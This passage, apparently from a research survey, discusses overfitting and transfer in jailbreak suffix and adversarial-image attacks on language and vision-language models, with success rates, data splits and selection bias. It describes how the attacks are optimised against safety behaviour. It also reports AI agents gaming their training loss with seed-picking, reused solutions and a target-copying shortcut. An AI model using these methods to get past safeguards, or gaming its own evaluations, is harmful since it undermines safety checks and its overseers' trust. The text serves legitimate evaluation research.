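Researchers commonly train a suffix on 25 requests and test it on 100 others. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026), in *Sockpuppetting*, follow the GCG paper in doing this with AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests released with GCG. They optimised each suffix on the first 25 rows and tested it on the next 100, which they call a validation set but use as the attack's test set.

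With 100 test requests, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 points. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis also ran the same suffixes on all 495 unused rows, which reduces the standard error to about 2 points. Every success rate stayed within a few points of the first result. The 495 rows include the original 100, but the overlap has little effect on the comparison. If the success rate on those 100 had been 10 points higher than on the other 395, it would still have been 8 points higher than on the full 495.

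Success rates varied widely between suffixes. On Llama-3.1-8B, one suffix succeeded on 71 of the 100 test requests and another on 3. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis report success only on unseen requests, so the generalisation gap could be as large as 29 points for the first suffix and 97 for the second. A low test score can also result from underfitting. One suffix for Qwen3-8B worked on only one test request, but its training loss was unusually high, so the search had probably failed to fit even the 25 training requests.

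When a paper omits the training score, a reader cannot take it from another paper. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis list five published success rates for GCG on AdvBench against the same model, Llama-2-7B, ranging from 23.7% to 88%. A gap between training and test scores calculated from two papers would mostly reflect differences in how the attack was run and judged.

AdvBench's rows are so alike that it is debatable whether the ones left out of the search count as new data. Nearly every row gives a command, such as "develop a strategy" or "create a tutorial", on a harmful subject, and comes with a target reply that restates the request. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, call the dataset "highly formulaic". The search never used the rows after the 25th, so they give a fair estimate of success on AdvBench.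 But a suffix that depends on AdvBench's sentence pattern would do well on all 495 of them and could fail on requests that people word differently.

Checking for duplicates solves only part of this problem. Rajput and Subramanyam (2026), in *SALSA*, verified that none of their 100 AdvBench test requests was among the instructions used to produce their training suffixes. This check excludes exact repeats but not paraphrases or the shared sentence pattern, so they also tested on a second collection, MaliciousInstruct.

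An attack can succeed much less often when the test requests come from a different collection than the training requests. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) reran an earlier attack that combines an image with a text suffix. They trained it on five requests per topic from SafeBench and tested it on the same model. It succeeded on 97.8% of unused SafeBench requests, 70.0% of AdvBench requests and 54.8% of MM-SafetyBench requests.

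Some of that drop reflects differences in how often the model complies without an attack. It complied with 18.4% of requests from SafeBench, 0.4% from AdvBench and 26.2% from MM-SafetyBench, so the attack added 79, 70 and 29 points. Testing only on SafeBench requests that weren't used to make the attack would have missed its smaller effect on MM-SafetyBench.

### Training and test success side by side

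Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, reports success on both training and test requests. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. Akar searched for suffixes that produce nearly the same activations from the input alone. The study used four small open models, with one direction that makes a model less likely to refuse and another that makes it answer in German, and Akar made reusable suffixes for three of them.

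For refusal, Akar split the requests in two ways. The first split has one training request from each of 22 categories of harm and 22 new test requests covering the same categories. The second has five training requests from each of four categories. Its test set has five new requests from each of those four categories and five from each of four categories that the search had not used. A classifier judged whether each reply actually complied.

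| Split | Model | Training requests | New requests, same categories | New categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 categories | Gemma-2-2B | 45.5% | 31.8% | none left |
| 22 categories | Qwen3-1.7B | 45.5% | 59.1% | none left |
| 22 categories | Llama-3.2-3B | 36.4% | 36.4% | none left |
| 4 categories | Gemma-2-2B | 45% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 categories | Qwen3-1.7B | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| 4 categories | Llama-3.2-3B | 65% | 60% | 50% |

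In the first split, the success rate of Gemma's suffix was 13.6 percentage points lower on new requests than on training requests, Qwen's was 13.6 points higher, and Llama's was the same. Together, the three suffixes succeeded on 28 of 66 training trials and 28 of 66 test trials, so the average gap was zero.

These percentages come from very few requests. Gemma fell from 10 successes to 7, and Qwen rose from 10 to 13. If a suffix had a true success rate of 42% on both sets, its results on the two sets would still differ by at least three successes, in either direction, more than four times in ten.

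Overfitting cannot explain Qwen's gain. The simplest explanation is chance. Akar used a single random seed for most runs and acknowledges that the scores may change with other seeds or prompts. The test requests may also have been easier, but that would probably have raised the other two models' scores too, and neither rose.

The second split gives slightly more reason to suspect overfitting. The combined success rate was 48% on the training requests, 45% on new requests from the same categories and 38% on new categories, as one would expect if the suffixes partly fit the subjects they were trained on. However, the 10-point drop from training requests to new categories is only about one standard error, even if the three models' results are treated as independent.

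Success on the training requests may be less inflated here than in other attacks, for two reasons. First, the search minimised a distance between activations, not the failure rate, and Akar notes that a suffix can match the activations closely and still fail. Second, the steering vector itself produced compliance on only 50% of the requests in the first split when added directly to Gemma's activations, so a suffix that reached 45.5% had little room to improve.

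The size of the gap also depends on how the researcher counts success. Akar also counted replies that contain no standard refusal phrase, a looser measure that gave rates about twice as high. By this measure, Gemma's suffix in the first split succeeded on 21 of 22 training requests and 14 of 22 test requests, a gap of 32 points. Chance would produce a difference that large only about 2% of the time, but this is the largest of a dozen such comparisons in the study, so it is weaker evidence than the 2% figure suggests.

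The clearest sign of overfitting comes from the harmless task. Akar trained suffixes on 20 ordinary English prompts to make the models answer in German, then tested them on 30 others. Success fell from 90.0% on the training prompts to 73.3% on the new ones for Gemma, and from 95.0% to 80.0% for Qwen, but rose from 95.0% to 96.7% for Llama. Overall, it fell from 93% to 83%.

Akar also tried having a larger model rewrite the German suffix as readable text halfway through the search. When GPT-5.5 did the rewriting, Gemma's suffix succeeded on 95.0% of the training prompts and 96.7% of the test prompts. This fits the argument for weighting candidates by their probability, which favours readable text, although the search kept changing the text after the rewrite. The same approach did not reliably help with refusal. In the four-category split, one rewritten suffix for Gemma succeeded on 55% of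 training requests, 20% of new ones and 15% of those from new categories.

### Suffixes made for a single request

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, trained each suffix on only one request. They collected 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 and tried each on 741 requests, 520 from AdvBench and 221 from StrongREJECT, whose requests are more specific and difficult than AdvBench's. A classifier graded each reply from 0 to 1, and a grade of at least 0.65 counted as a success.

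Most of the suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Ben-Tov and colleagues take this as evidence that suffixes made for one request often generalise. The 2% threshold is low, though, at 15 of the 741 requests. It also has to be compared with the success rate without an attack. Akar's four unattacked models, including a version of Gemma 2, complied with 4.5% to 13.6% of 22 harmful requests, although Akar used different requests and a different classifier.

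Ben-Tov and colleagues got the 1,200 suffixes from 300 searches by including versions from intermediate steps, and they made sure that the collection covered a range of strengths. The share above 2% therefore does not predict how a new search would turn out.

A smaller experiment by Ben-Tov and colleagues gives a better idea of a typical result. They picked ten requests at random, optimised a suffix for each, and repeated this with three random seeds. On average, the suffixes worked on 11.2% of the test requests for Gemma 2, 2.1% for Llama 3.1 and 35.1% for Qwen 2.5. If every suffix worked on its own request, the average gaps between success on that request and success on the test requests would be 89, 98 and 65 percentage points. Kim and colleagues' perturbations for single images varied similarly.

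Training on more requests did not always help. Ben-Tov and colleagues compared the ten single-request suffixes with one suffix trained on all ten requests, using the same amount of computation. None of the single-request suffixes did better on Gemma 2 in any of the three repeats, but more than a third did on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Choosing the best of the ten by these test scores would introduce selection bias, but with about 700 requests the bias would be at most about 3 points.

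Ben-Tov and colleagues also examined why some suffixes generalise. They measured how much the suffix and the request each contribute to the model's internal state just before it starts its reply. In successful attacks, the suffix dominated and the request contributed very little. Across 350 suffixes for Gemma 2, those with more influence on the model worked on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Zhang, Benz and colleagues found something similar with universal noise patterns. If the request hardly affects the model's state, the suffix's success is less likely to depend on which request it is attached to. A correlation of 0.55 is only moderate, however, so much of the difference between suffixes must have other causes.

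Dotsinski and Eustratiadis found that suffixes trained on 25 requests did better on new requests than suffixes trained on one request did on that same request. They suggest that the single-request suffixes somehow "overfit". These suffixes could be overfitting to the loss, if they make the phrase of agreement likely but the model then refuses. They cannot be overfitting to the request, because each was tested on the request it was trained on.

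The stopping rule is another possible cause. The search for a single request stopped as soon as the model's most likely reply began with the target phrase. With 25 requests, this had to be true of all 25, so the search could run longer. Running both searches for the same number of steps would help separate these explanations.

### Fitting the requests and fitting the model

A suffix or image can fit two things too closely, the requests used to make it and the model it was made against. Let $f$ be the attacked model and $f'$ another one. The total fall in success, from the training requests on $f$ to new requests on $f'$, is

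$$\big[\hat S_n(\delta,f)-S(\delta,f)\big]+\big[S(\delta,f)-S(\delta,f')\big].$$

The first bracket is the generalisation gap, which more training requests should reduce. The second is the loss in transfer, which can remain large even with unlimited training requests. A study that tests only on new models measures the sum of the two. Rajput and Subramanyam trained a generator on 1,686 suffixes from Ben-Tov and colleagues' collection and tested its output only on models that were not used to make those suffixes. They counted a request as met if any of several sampled suffixes worked. Their success rates measure transfer, but not how much of any failure comes from the requests.

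Akar's results separate the effect of new requests from the effect of a new model. In the 22-category split, the suffixes succeeded on an average of 42% of training requests and 42% of new requests. Akar then tried the suffixes on five other models from the same families, using the training requests so that only the model changed. The average success rate fell to 11%, which is within the range of the unattacked models. Qwen's suffix was a partial exception, succeeding on 32% of requests on an older model of similar size.

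Schaeffer and colleagues found the same pattern with images in a study of more than 40 vision-language models, which take a picture and text as input and reply in text. They optimised a single picture, rather than added words, to make a model comply with whatever harmful request came with it. Their AdvBench experiments used 416 requests for training and 104 for testing, and a larger set they generated had 48,000 for training and 12,000 for testing.

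The search ran for 50,000 steps with eight requests per step, so it went through the 416 AdvBench requests about 960 times. That much repetition could have overfitted the pictures to those requests, but they also worked on unseen requests for every model they were optimised against. When Schaeffer and colleagues optimised one picture against eight models at once, it worked on all eight, and the search took about as many steps as for a single model.

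The images barely transferred to other models, even when the two models shared the same image-processing network or the same language model, or when the search had used eight models instead of one. Schaeffer and colleagues found transfer only between near-identical models. They tested four that started from the same weights and differed only in whether their training included extra data. An image made for the first scored about 87.5% on that model, as judged by another language model, and between 40% and 60% on the other three. These three scored about 15% before the attack, so the image kept between a third and three-fifths of its effect.

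The attack could weaken even when the same model was only trained further. A picture made for a model after one pass through its training data became less effective as training continued. After three passes, the model's score was about 40% with the attack, compared with 30% without it. Another model with the same starting weights, trained in two stages instead of one, was not affected at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the images have too many degrees of freedom. An image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values, each with 256 possible settings, so there are roughly $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$ possible images, compared with about $10^{100}$ possible 20-token suffixes. The search can therefore easily find an image that works on one model, or on eight, but not on models in general.

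The number of possible pictures cannot be the whole explanation, because it should make overfitting to the requests just as easy, yet the pictures worked on new requests. The difference may be that the search had hundreds or thousands of requests to learn from but at most eight models. Each model is in effect only one training example for transfer to new models.

Another experiment supports this interpretation. Schaeffer and colleagues ran the search on groups of models closely related to a target, leaving out the target itself. Transfer to the target improved as the group grew from one model to two and then eight, and with eight it was almost as strong as a direct attack. The model trained in two stages was again the exception. Eight models were enough when the target closely resembled them, and a small sample of requests may likewise be enough when new requests follow the same pattern.

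Schaeffer and colleagues contrast their pictures with text suffixes, which earlier work had found to transfer well between models. Akar's results make that contrast less clear, because those suffixes also mostly failed on other models. Reports of successful transfer also need a comparison with no attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues took one published example of a picture that supposedly transferred and gave the model the same request without the picture, its answer was almost identical.

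### A picture that transfers better

In February 2026, Cui and colleagues obtained much better transfer with a picture optimised against a single model, Qwen2-VL-7B. They made two main changes. First, they restricted the picture by randomly shifting, rotating and resizing it during the search, limiting its range of colours, and penalising abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. Second, they changed the loss to reward replies close in meaning to the target, where earlier attacks had required the exact words. They also reworded the requests that accompany the picture.

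The table compares the result with the earlier image-and-text attack, which Cui and colleagues trained on the same requests and the same model.

| Test requests | Tested on | No attack | Earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench, unused requests | Attacked model | 18.4% | 97.8% | 81.6% |
| SafeBench, unused requests | Average of five others | 40.6% | 20.0% | 71.0% |
| AdvBench | Attacked model | 0.4% | 70.0% | 72.7% |
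| AdvBench | Average of five others | 6.0% | 5.2% | 52.2% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Attacked model | 26.2% | 54.8% | 57.3% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Average of five others | 35.1% | 21.8% | 58.5% |

The earlier attack overfitted so closely to the model it was made on that it was worse than no attack on the other five, halving their average compliance with SafeBench requests. It was almost perfect on the original model, even for SafeBench requests that weren't used to make it, so testing it on new requests but not on other models would have made it look like the better attack.

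The 71.0% for the new attack overstates the effect of the picture, since the other models already complied with 40.6% of the SafeBench requests. One of them, LLaVA-v1.6, complied with 80.3% without the attack and 88.3% with it. When Cui and colleagues gave it the reworded requests without the picture, it complied with 92.1%, so the picture did not help on that model. Across four of the five other models, compliance was 40.8% with the reworded requests alone and 71.8% with the picture added.

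Cui and colleagues also removed the restrictions on the picture while keeping the new loss. On SafeBench requests, success rose from 81.6% to 89.8% on the attacked model but fell from 71.8% to 52.0% on the other four. This is direct evidence of overfitting to the model, because the requests were the same in both cases and the search had used none of them.

The restrictions may also have reduced overfitting to the requests. The unrestricted picture did better on requests like those it was trained on, but on AdvBench, which comes from a different source, the restricted picture did better even on the attacked model, with 72.7% against 63.3%. Cui and colleagues tested only one picture for each version, so this difference could also vary from one search to the next.

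They used the SafeBench test requests to compare strengths of the smoothness penalty on two of the other models, so those requests also served as validation data. The selection bias is probably small, because they kept a setting that did not have the highest score.

Transfer was much weaker on commercial models. On a combined set of less extreme requests, the new attack raised compliance from 26% to 39% on GPT-4.1-nano, from 28% to 42% on Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and from 6% to 16% on Claude-3-haiku. It did little or nothing to raise compliance on two larger models from 2025, with GPT-5 going from 24% to 26% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 falling from 30% to 20%. These rates are consistent with a test set of about 50 requests, in which case the increase on GPT-5 was a single request. Cui and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to size, since both models are far larger than the one they used to make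 the picture, but they lacked the computing power to test this with a larger model.

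## Tracking validation performance while the attack is optimised

Success on the attack training set usually rises during optimisation, whether or not the perturbation is getting better on new inputs. To check, a researcher can save versions of the perturbation along the way and score them on a validation set that the search does not use. If these scores show overfitting, the researcher can go back to an earlier version. But when a version is chosen for its high validation score, that score also overestimates success on new inputs, so the reported result has to come from a third set.

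### The procedure

1. Divide the inputs at random into training, validation and test sets before the search begins. Near-duplicates, such as photographs of one scene or rewordings of one request, go into the same set.
2. Write down how often to save a version, when to stop, and how to choose the version to keep.
3. Optimise on the training set only, saving a version at each interval.
4. Score each saved version on the validation set, and on the training set for comparison.
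5. Choose one version by the rule.
6. Score that version once on the test set and report the result.

The rule for choosing which version of the perturbation to keep has to be set before the researcher sees the validation curves, because afterwards they can find a reason to prefer almost any version. The test set also stops being an independent check if the researcher optimises the attack further after a disappointing result. *SoL-Pi* (2026), which uses an AI agent to search for ways to make other agents' software more efficient, freezes the candidate before its final evaluation and, if it fails, rejects it without further optimisation.

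In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) optimised images to control a vision-language model's replies. They trained on instructions from a collection of 52,000, and held out 100 for validation and 1,000 for testing. After up to 12 hours of optimisation, they chose the version with the highest validation success and reported its success on the test instructions. It makes sense for the test set to be larger, because the success rate measured on it has to be accurate, while the validation set is only used to rank versions. For a success rate of 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points with 100 instructions and 1.3 with 1,000.

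Another experiment used only 25 validation requests and 100 test requests. The researchers also used the validation set to choose among three learning rates, which control the size of each step. Each validation request counted for 4 percentage points, so a single reply could decide the choice. This does not bias the test score, but the researchers may have tested a weaker perturbation as a result. A language model judged the validation replies, while the researchers judged the test replies by hand, so the two scores could also differ because of the judge.

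The validation inputs can come from a different source than the test inputs. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, optimised noise patterns without using photographs. Every 200 or 400 steps, they measured the fooling rate on 1,000 Pascal VOC photographs. When the rate stopped rising, they kept the best recent version and tested it on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The fooling rate on Pascal VOC is a poor estimate of the rate on ImageNet, but it may still rank the versions roughly correctly.

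Other attacks omit one of the three sets. *LARGO* (2025), which optimises reusable suffixes, scores the suffix on separate "test" queries after every pass and uses a success threshold to decide when to stop. Those queries therefore serve as a validation set, and the success rate on them at the stopping point is probably too high. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis use no validation data. They stop when every training request succeeds or when the best candidate has not changed for a set number of steps. This keeps their test requests separate, but it cannot show when success on new requests has stopped rising.

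### Five saved versions

Suppose a researcher optimises a universal perturbation for images, saves five versions, and scores each on the same 100 validation images. The researcher then keeps the version with the highest validation success and tests it on 1,000 new images. The last column gives the true success rates, which nobody would know in practice.

| Step | Training success | Validation success | Test success | True success rate |
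|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51% | 47% | not tested | 48% |
| 200 | 68% | 61% | not tested | 60% |
| 300 | 82% | 66% | not tested | 65% |
| 400 | 90% | 68% | 63% | 63% |
| 500 | 96% | 60% | not tested | 58% |

Training success is highest at step 500, but that version of the perturbation does worse on new images than any since step 100. The rule picks the version from step 400, which scores 68% on validation and 63% on test, but the best version is from step 300.

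The 68% is too high because of how the researcher chose the version. With 100 images, a success rate near 65% has a standard error of about 4.8 points. The version from step 400 has a lower true success rate than the one from step 300, so it can score higher only if these 100 images happen to favour it. If the two versions' outcomes have a correlation of 0.75, this happens more than one time in four.

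The bias remains even if all the versions are equally good, because the researcher still selects the luckiest one, as when an attacker picks the best of 50 candidates. With five equally good versions and the same correlation, the winning validation score would be about 2.8 points too high on average. With 1,000 validation images, it would be about 0.9 points too high. The test score does not have this bias, because the researcher would have reported it whether it was high or low.

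In the example, the winning validation score is 5 points too high, and the chosen version is 2 points worse than an earlier one. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) distinguishes these two problems in the tuning of prediction models. It calls the second "overtuning" and measures it as a fraction of the largest true improvement that tuning had achieved. Here that improvement is 17 points, from 48% to 65%, so about 12% of it was lost by choosing the later version.

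They re-examined tuning runs from seven earlier studies, leaving out the 38.5% of runs in which tuning barely improved test performance. About 60% of the remaining runs had no overtuning. In about 10%, overtuning was severe, meaning the chosen settings did worse on new data than the first ones tried. Inflated validation scores are thus common and often don't harm the choice of settings, but they are still the wrong scores to report.

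### Reading the two curves

When training and validation success both rise, the perturbation is still improving on new inputs. The gap between the two rates may also grow, as it does in the example, from 4 points at step 100 to 16 at step 300. This is no reason to stop, because the later perturbation succeeds more often on both sets.

When training success rises and validation success stalls, the search is mostly fitting the training inputs. More steps are unlikely to help, but more inputs may. *Semantic Router* (2025) shows the effect of adding inputs for universal image perturbations that control vision-language models. With 10 training images, a perturbation for LLaVA succeeded on nearly all of them but on only 10% of a fixed set of 20 test images. With 50, test success rose to 95%. Twenty test images give only rough estimates, but the gap of almost 90 points between training and test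 success is too large to be chance. Few other studies have measured this gap so directly.

If validation success falls while training success keeps rising, the attack is overfitting the training set, and the researcher should go back to an earlier saved version. The same pattern can appear when a setting changes instead of the number of steps. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025), lengthening a reusable suffix from 20 tokens to 25 lowered its success on held-out samples to 64.1%, and lengthening it to 30 lowered it to 45.5%. The researchers leave the balance between training and test performance to future work. As with the suffixes that Lapid and colleagues evolved, only the training scores would show whether the drop came from overfitting or from a less effective search.

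Choosing the length of the optimisation run by success on the training data would be a mistake. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) describes choosing settings by training error as a "more extreme and direct form of overtuning" than choosing them by validation error.

If attack success stays low on both the training and validation inputs, the perturbation is underfitting, and going back to an earlier version of it will not help.

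### Noise and cost

A validation curve fluctuates even when the perturbation is improving steadily. Suppose the true success rate rises by 1 point between two checks, because the attack starts working on 3% of images and stops working on another 2%. On 100 validation images, the measured score falls about one time in four. If the perturbation keeps improving at this rate, a rule that stops the attack at the first fall will probably stop it within three checks, too early.

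Researchers often use a patience rule, which stops the search only after a set number of checks without a new best score, and then return the best saved version rather than the last one. When versions are saved, stopping early mainly saves computation. Schneider and colleagues examined one published early-stopping rule and found that it reduced the size of overtuning only slightly. They suggest that stopping too soon may prevent the search from finding settings that really are better.

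The validation images should stay the same throughout the run, so that successive versions of the perturbation share much of the same sampling error. If the attack changes its batch during the search, as some genetic algorithms do, the training curve also needs a fixed sample of training images.

Validation often adds few queries to the attacked model. The genetic algorithm that Wang and colleagues ran on ImageNet used about 205,000 image evaluations. Scoring its best candidate on a fixed set of 1,000 validation images after each of its 16 batches would have added 16,000 evaluations, or about 8%. Scoring all 50 candidates each time would have added 800,000 and given the researchers many more scores to choose from.

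A search over many settings can save queries by testing poor candidates only briefly. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) did this with combinations of attack algorithms, settings and loss functions. They scored every combination on a small sample of images and kept the best quarter, then repeated this with the survivors, doubling the sample each time. Starting with 64 combinations and 100 images, three rounds take 11,200 attack runs, compared with 25,600 for testing every combination on 400 images.

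The method also reduces selection bias but doesn't eliminate it, because each larger sample includes the earlier images. A combination that scored well by chance on the first 100 images keeps half of that advantage on 200 and a quarter on 400. Evaluating the chosen combination on a separate test set removes the remaining bias.

### Loss or success

A researcher can track either the validation loss or the validation success rate. Loss is more sensitive, since it can change even when the attack succeeds and fails on the same inputs as before. With 25 requests, there are only 26 possible success rates, so many versions of the attack have the same rate. Yao and colleagues added a small loss term to their score to distinguish between attacks that succeeded equally often on a small sample.

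With language models, loss also takes less compute to measure than success. A researcher can compute the loss for a target reply in one pass through the model, whereas measuring success means generating a whole reply and judging it. In *Neural Exec* (2024), an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, the search continues as long as the average loss on 100 validation examples keeps falling, usually for 150 to 250 steps. The researchers then report the success rate on 100 different examples.

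Validation loss can improve while attack success gets worse, and vice versa, because a few requests with a very high loss can dominate the average, and a model may still refuse when the loss is low. A researcher making a claim about success should measure it at least occasionally, to check that the perturbation with the lowest loss is also among the most successful.

In 14,400 runs with prediction models, Schneider and colleagues found that tuning by log loss, which measures how much probability a model gives to the right label, made overtuning slightly more likely than tuning by accuracy did. But when overtuning occurred, its relative size was less than half as large with log loss. The amount of data had a larger effect on how often overtuning occurred, and using 5,000 examples instead of 500 roughly halved the odds. They studied classifiers for tabular data, so the sizes of these effects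 may not carry over to attacks.

### Overfitting through an attack's settings

*Claudini* (2026) gives the most detailed evidence of overfitting caused by the choice of settings and the design of the algorithm. The researchers gave AI agents a library of 33 existing algorithms that search for adversarial suffixes and told them to write better ones. An agent wrote an algorithm, ran it within a fixed computing budget, read the result and tried again. For comparison, the researchers tuned 25 of the existing algorithms with Optuna, a program that searches for good settings, with 100 trials each.

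In the main task, the algorithm had to find a 15-token suffix that made a language model produce a given sequence of 10 random tokens. Random targets have no meaning to exploit, so a low loss should reflect a good search. The agents and Optuna developed their methods on five of these targets, and the researchers then ran the finished methods on targets not used in development.

Each target gets its own suffix, which makes this a per-input attack. Only the algorithm and its settings carry over between targets, so only these can overfit. During tuning with Optuna, the loss on the five training targets kept falling while the loss on the held-out targets stalled.

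The table gives average losses on Qwen2.5-7B, with standard deviations. Lower is better, and the gap is the held-out loss minus the training loss.

| Method | Training loss | Held-out loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing method, original settings | 3.78 ± 0.9 | 4.02 ± 1.0 | 0.24 |
| Same method, tuned with Optuna | 1.70 ± 1.4 | 2.45 ± 1.2 | 0.75 |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 ± 0.2 | 0.26 ± 0.4 | 0.14 |
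| Written by Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 ± 0.4 | 0.24 ± 0.4 | −0.04 |
| Written by GPT-5.5 | 1.06 ± 0.4 | 2.10 ± 1.4 | 1.04 |
| Written by GLM-5.1 | 1.89 ± 1.2 | 3.64 ± 1.9 | 1.75 |

Tuning the existing method lowered its training loss by 2.08 and its held-out loss by 1.57, so about three quarters of the improvement carried over to new targets. The gap between the two losses grew from 0.24 to 0.75. The original method had not been tuned on these targets, so its gap of 0.24 may mean that the held-out targets are slightly harder. If so, tuning accounts for only about 0.5 of the 0.75.

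The spreads are too large for any single gap to be strong evidence. If the standard deviation of 1.4 describes variation between the five training targets, their average alone has a standard error of about 0.6. The widening gap is more convincing because the researchers also saw the two curves separate during tuning.

The methods written by Claude and Kimi had small gaps between training and held-out loss, and the researchers conclude that Claude's gains, unlike Optuna's, carried over to new targets. The methods from GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 had larger gaps than the tuned existing method, so this was not true of agents in general. The comparison also depends on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. A training loss of 0.12 is close to the minimum of zero, so a method that reaches it is unlikely to have a large absolute gap unless it fails badly on new targets. As a ratio, Claude's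 held-out loss was more than twice its training loss, while the tuned method's was only 44% higher. Still, Claude's and Kimi's methods had by far the lowest held-out losses in the table, which matters more to someone who wants a strong attack.

Tuning did not help every existing method. The researchers report held-out losses for 12 of them before and after tuning. On Qwen2.5-7B, the model used for tuning, nine improved and three got slightly worse, even though the tuned settings were the best of 100 trials on the training targets. The three losses rose by 0.02, 0.39 and 0.69, all within the spread of the results.

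Settings can also fit one model too closely. Tuning the ADC method on Qwen2.5-7B lowered the held-out loss on that model from 8.62 to 5.24, but raised it on all four of the other models, including from 6.63 to 10.89 on Llama-2-7B. Tuning another method, I-GCG, lowered the held-out loss on all five models. If validation had used only Qwen, both sets of settings would have looked like clear improvements.

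### Seeds, old solutions and shortcuts

An agent can lower the training loss without improving its algorithm. In *Claudini*, Claude developed attacks against one safety classifier, using a single training request and 40 held-out ones. In one run, legitimate changes lowered the training loss to 1.188 at best. Claude then tried many random seeds, which determine the starting suffix, and tuned the algorithm around the best one, lowering the loss to 0.602. Next, it started each search from the finished suffix of the previous one, which lowered the loss to 0.028. Neither trick helped on the held-out requests.

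A seed that happens to work well on one request has no advantage on another. Starting the search from a suffix already optimised for a request gives it many times the permitted computing budget on that request, but doesn't help with a new request, which has no earlier solution to reuse. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in automated research more generally: if an evaluation accepts a score from a single seed, an agent can run many seeds and report the best, which raises the score without changing the method.

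One safeguard is to rerun the best configuration with new seeds. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), the researchers first measure how much results vary between seeds on each problem. They then rerun the agent's best configuration and accept it only if its improvement exceeds that variation by a fixed margin.

New seeds and held-out targets will not expose every shortcut. In the random-target task, GPT-5.5 put the target into the starting input. This gave a training loss of 0.09 and a held-out loss of 0.04, lower than any method in the table, because the shortcut works on every target of this kind. The researchers excluded it from the main comparison and told the agent not to use it. On a different task and model, the shortcut method did worse than the best tuned existing method. Validation data from the same source as the training data could not have revealed this weakness.

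### Choosing the version to report

For the random-target results, the researchers took each agent's version with the lowest training loss, leaving aside the shortcut, and reported its held-out loss. This makes the training losses in that table somewhat too low, but it does not bias the held-out losses because they were not used to choose the versions.

For the safety classifier, they ran the agent twice, for 100 iterations each time, and reported the version from each run with the highest success on the 40 held-out requests. These versions succeeded on 30 (75%) and 32 (80%) of the requests. This selection made the held-out requests a validation set, and there was no third set to test the chosen versions on.

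The size of the bias is uncertain. If all 100 versions truly succeeded on 80% of requests and their errors were independent, the best would score about 14 points too high. Many versions shared most of their code, which makes the bias smaller, and some were probably much better than others. The best existing method succeeded on 47.5%, so selection bias is unlikely to explain the whole difference. In the second run, the winner was also the last of the 100 versions, so always reporting the final version would have given the same result. The 75% from the first run is harder to interpret, because an appendix gives 40% for the same version.

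Splitting the 40 requests into 20 for choosing and 20 for testing would have removed the bias, but the test score would have had a standard error of about 9 points. Using more requests would be better. If no more are available, the researchers could choose by training loss, as they did for the random targets, and test on all 40.

Long searches by agents add a further difficulty, because each validation score influences what the agent tries next. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) addressed this in a system whose agents build prediction models. It split the available data into 80% for training, 10% for scoring candidates during the search and 10% for choosing the final one. The agents saw only scores from the search set, and the competition's own test data remained separate. *AIRA2* found that noise in the evaluation, more than memorisation of data, had caused the "overfitting"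 reported for earlier agents. For example, inconsistent data splits had let weaker candidates survive because of a lucky seed.

Reserving a separate set for the final choice leaves less data for everything else. Schneider and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doing so made the chosen settings perform worse on new data. An attacker with only a few dozen requests may do better with one validation set, as long as the test set remains untouched.

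Another option is to give the agent less information. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, told their agents only whether each new model had beaten the best so far. On eight machine-learning tasks, agents with this one-bit feedback did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. Ordinary searches overfitted little with either kind of feedback. But when the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs, that score was more than 10% better than the held-out score at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

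One-bit feedback also makes it possible to bound the error, because the agent's choices can depend on the validation data only through a short list of yes-or-no answers. With 50 submissions, at most seven improvements and 5,000 validation examples, the bound puts the seventh improvement's score within 4.7 points of its true value. With 1,000 examples, the bound is 10.5 points. A test set of 1,000 new examples, used once on the finished version, gives a bound of 4.3 points regardless of what the agent saw during the search.

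## What overfitting does to reported robustness

A test score on new inputs shows how well one finished perturbation works. Researchers also use such scores to judge how robust a model is, but an overfitted attack can score low on new inputs and make the model look more robust than it is. Scoring a reusable attack on the data used to make it causes the opposite error, because it makes the attack look too strong.

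### Too high and too low

Suppose a researcher optimises a suffix on 25 requests, and it succeeds on 22 of them, or 88%. Its true success rate on new requests from the same source is 55%. A paper that reports 88% overstates the suffix's success rate on new requests by 33 percentage points.

Overfitting can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. Suppose a developer tests a defended image classifier with a universal perturbation made from 100 images. The perturbation fools the classifier on 95% of those images but only 30% of 5,000 new ones, and the developer reports the 30%. That figure is accurate for this perturbation, but if an attacker with 10,000 images could make one that fools the classifier on 75% of new images, the report understates the classifier's vulnerability by 45 percentage points.

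Differences of this size occurred between the perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made for GoogLeNet from 500 images and from 10,000. More data does not always help, though. In *Towards Imperceptible Universal Attacks on Texture Recognition* (2020), the fooling rate stayed about the same when the attack used only 1% of the 48,875 training photographs of materials, or about 490. A tester can check whether more images would help by making perturbations from different numbers of images and seeing whether success on new images is still rising.

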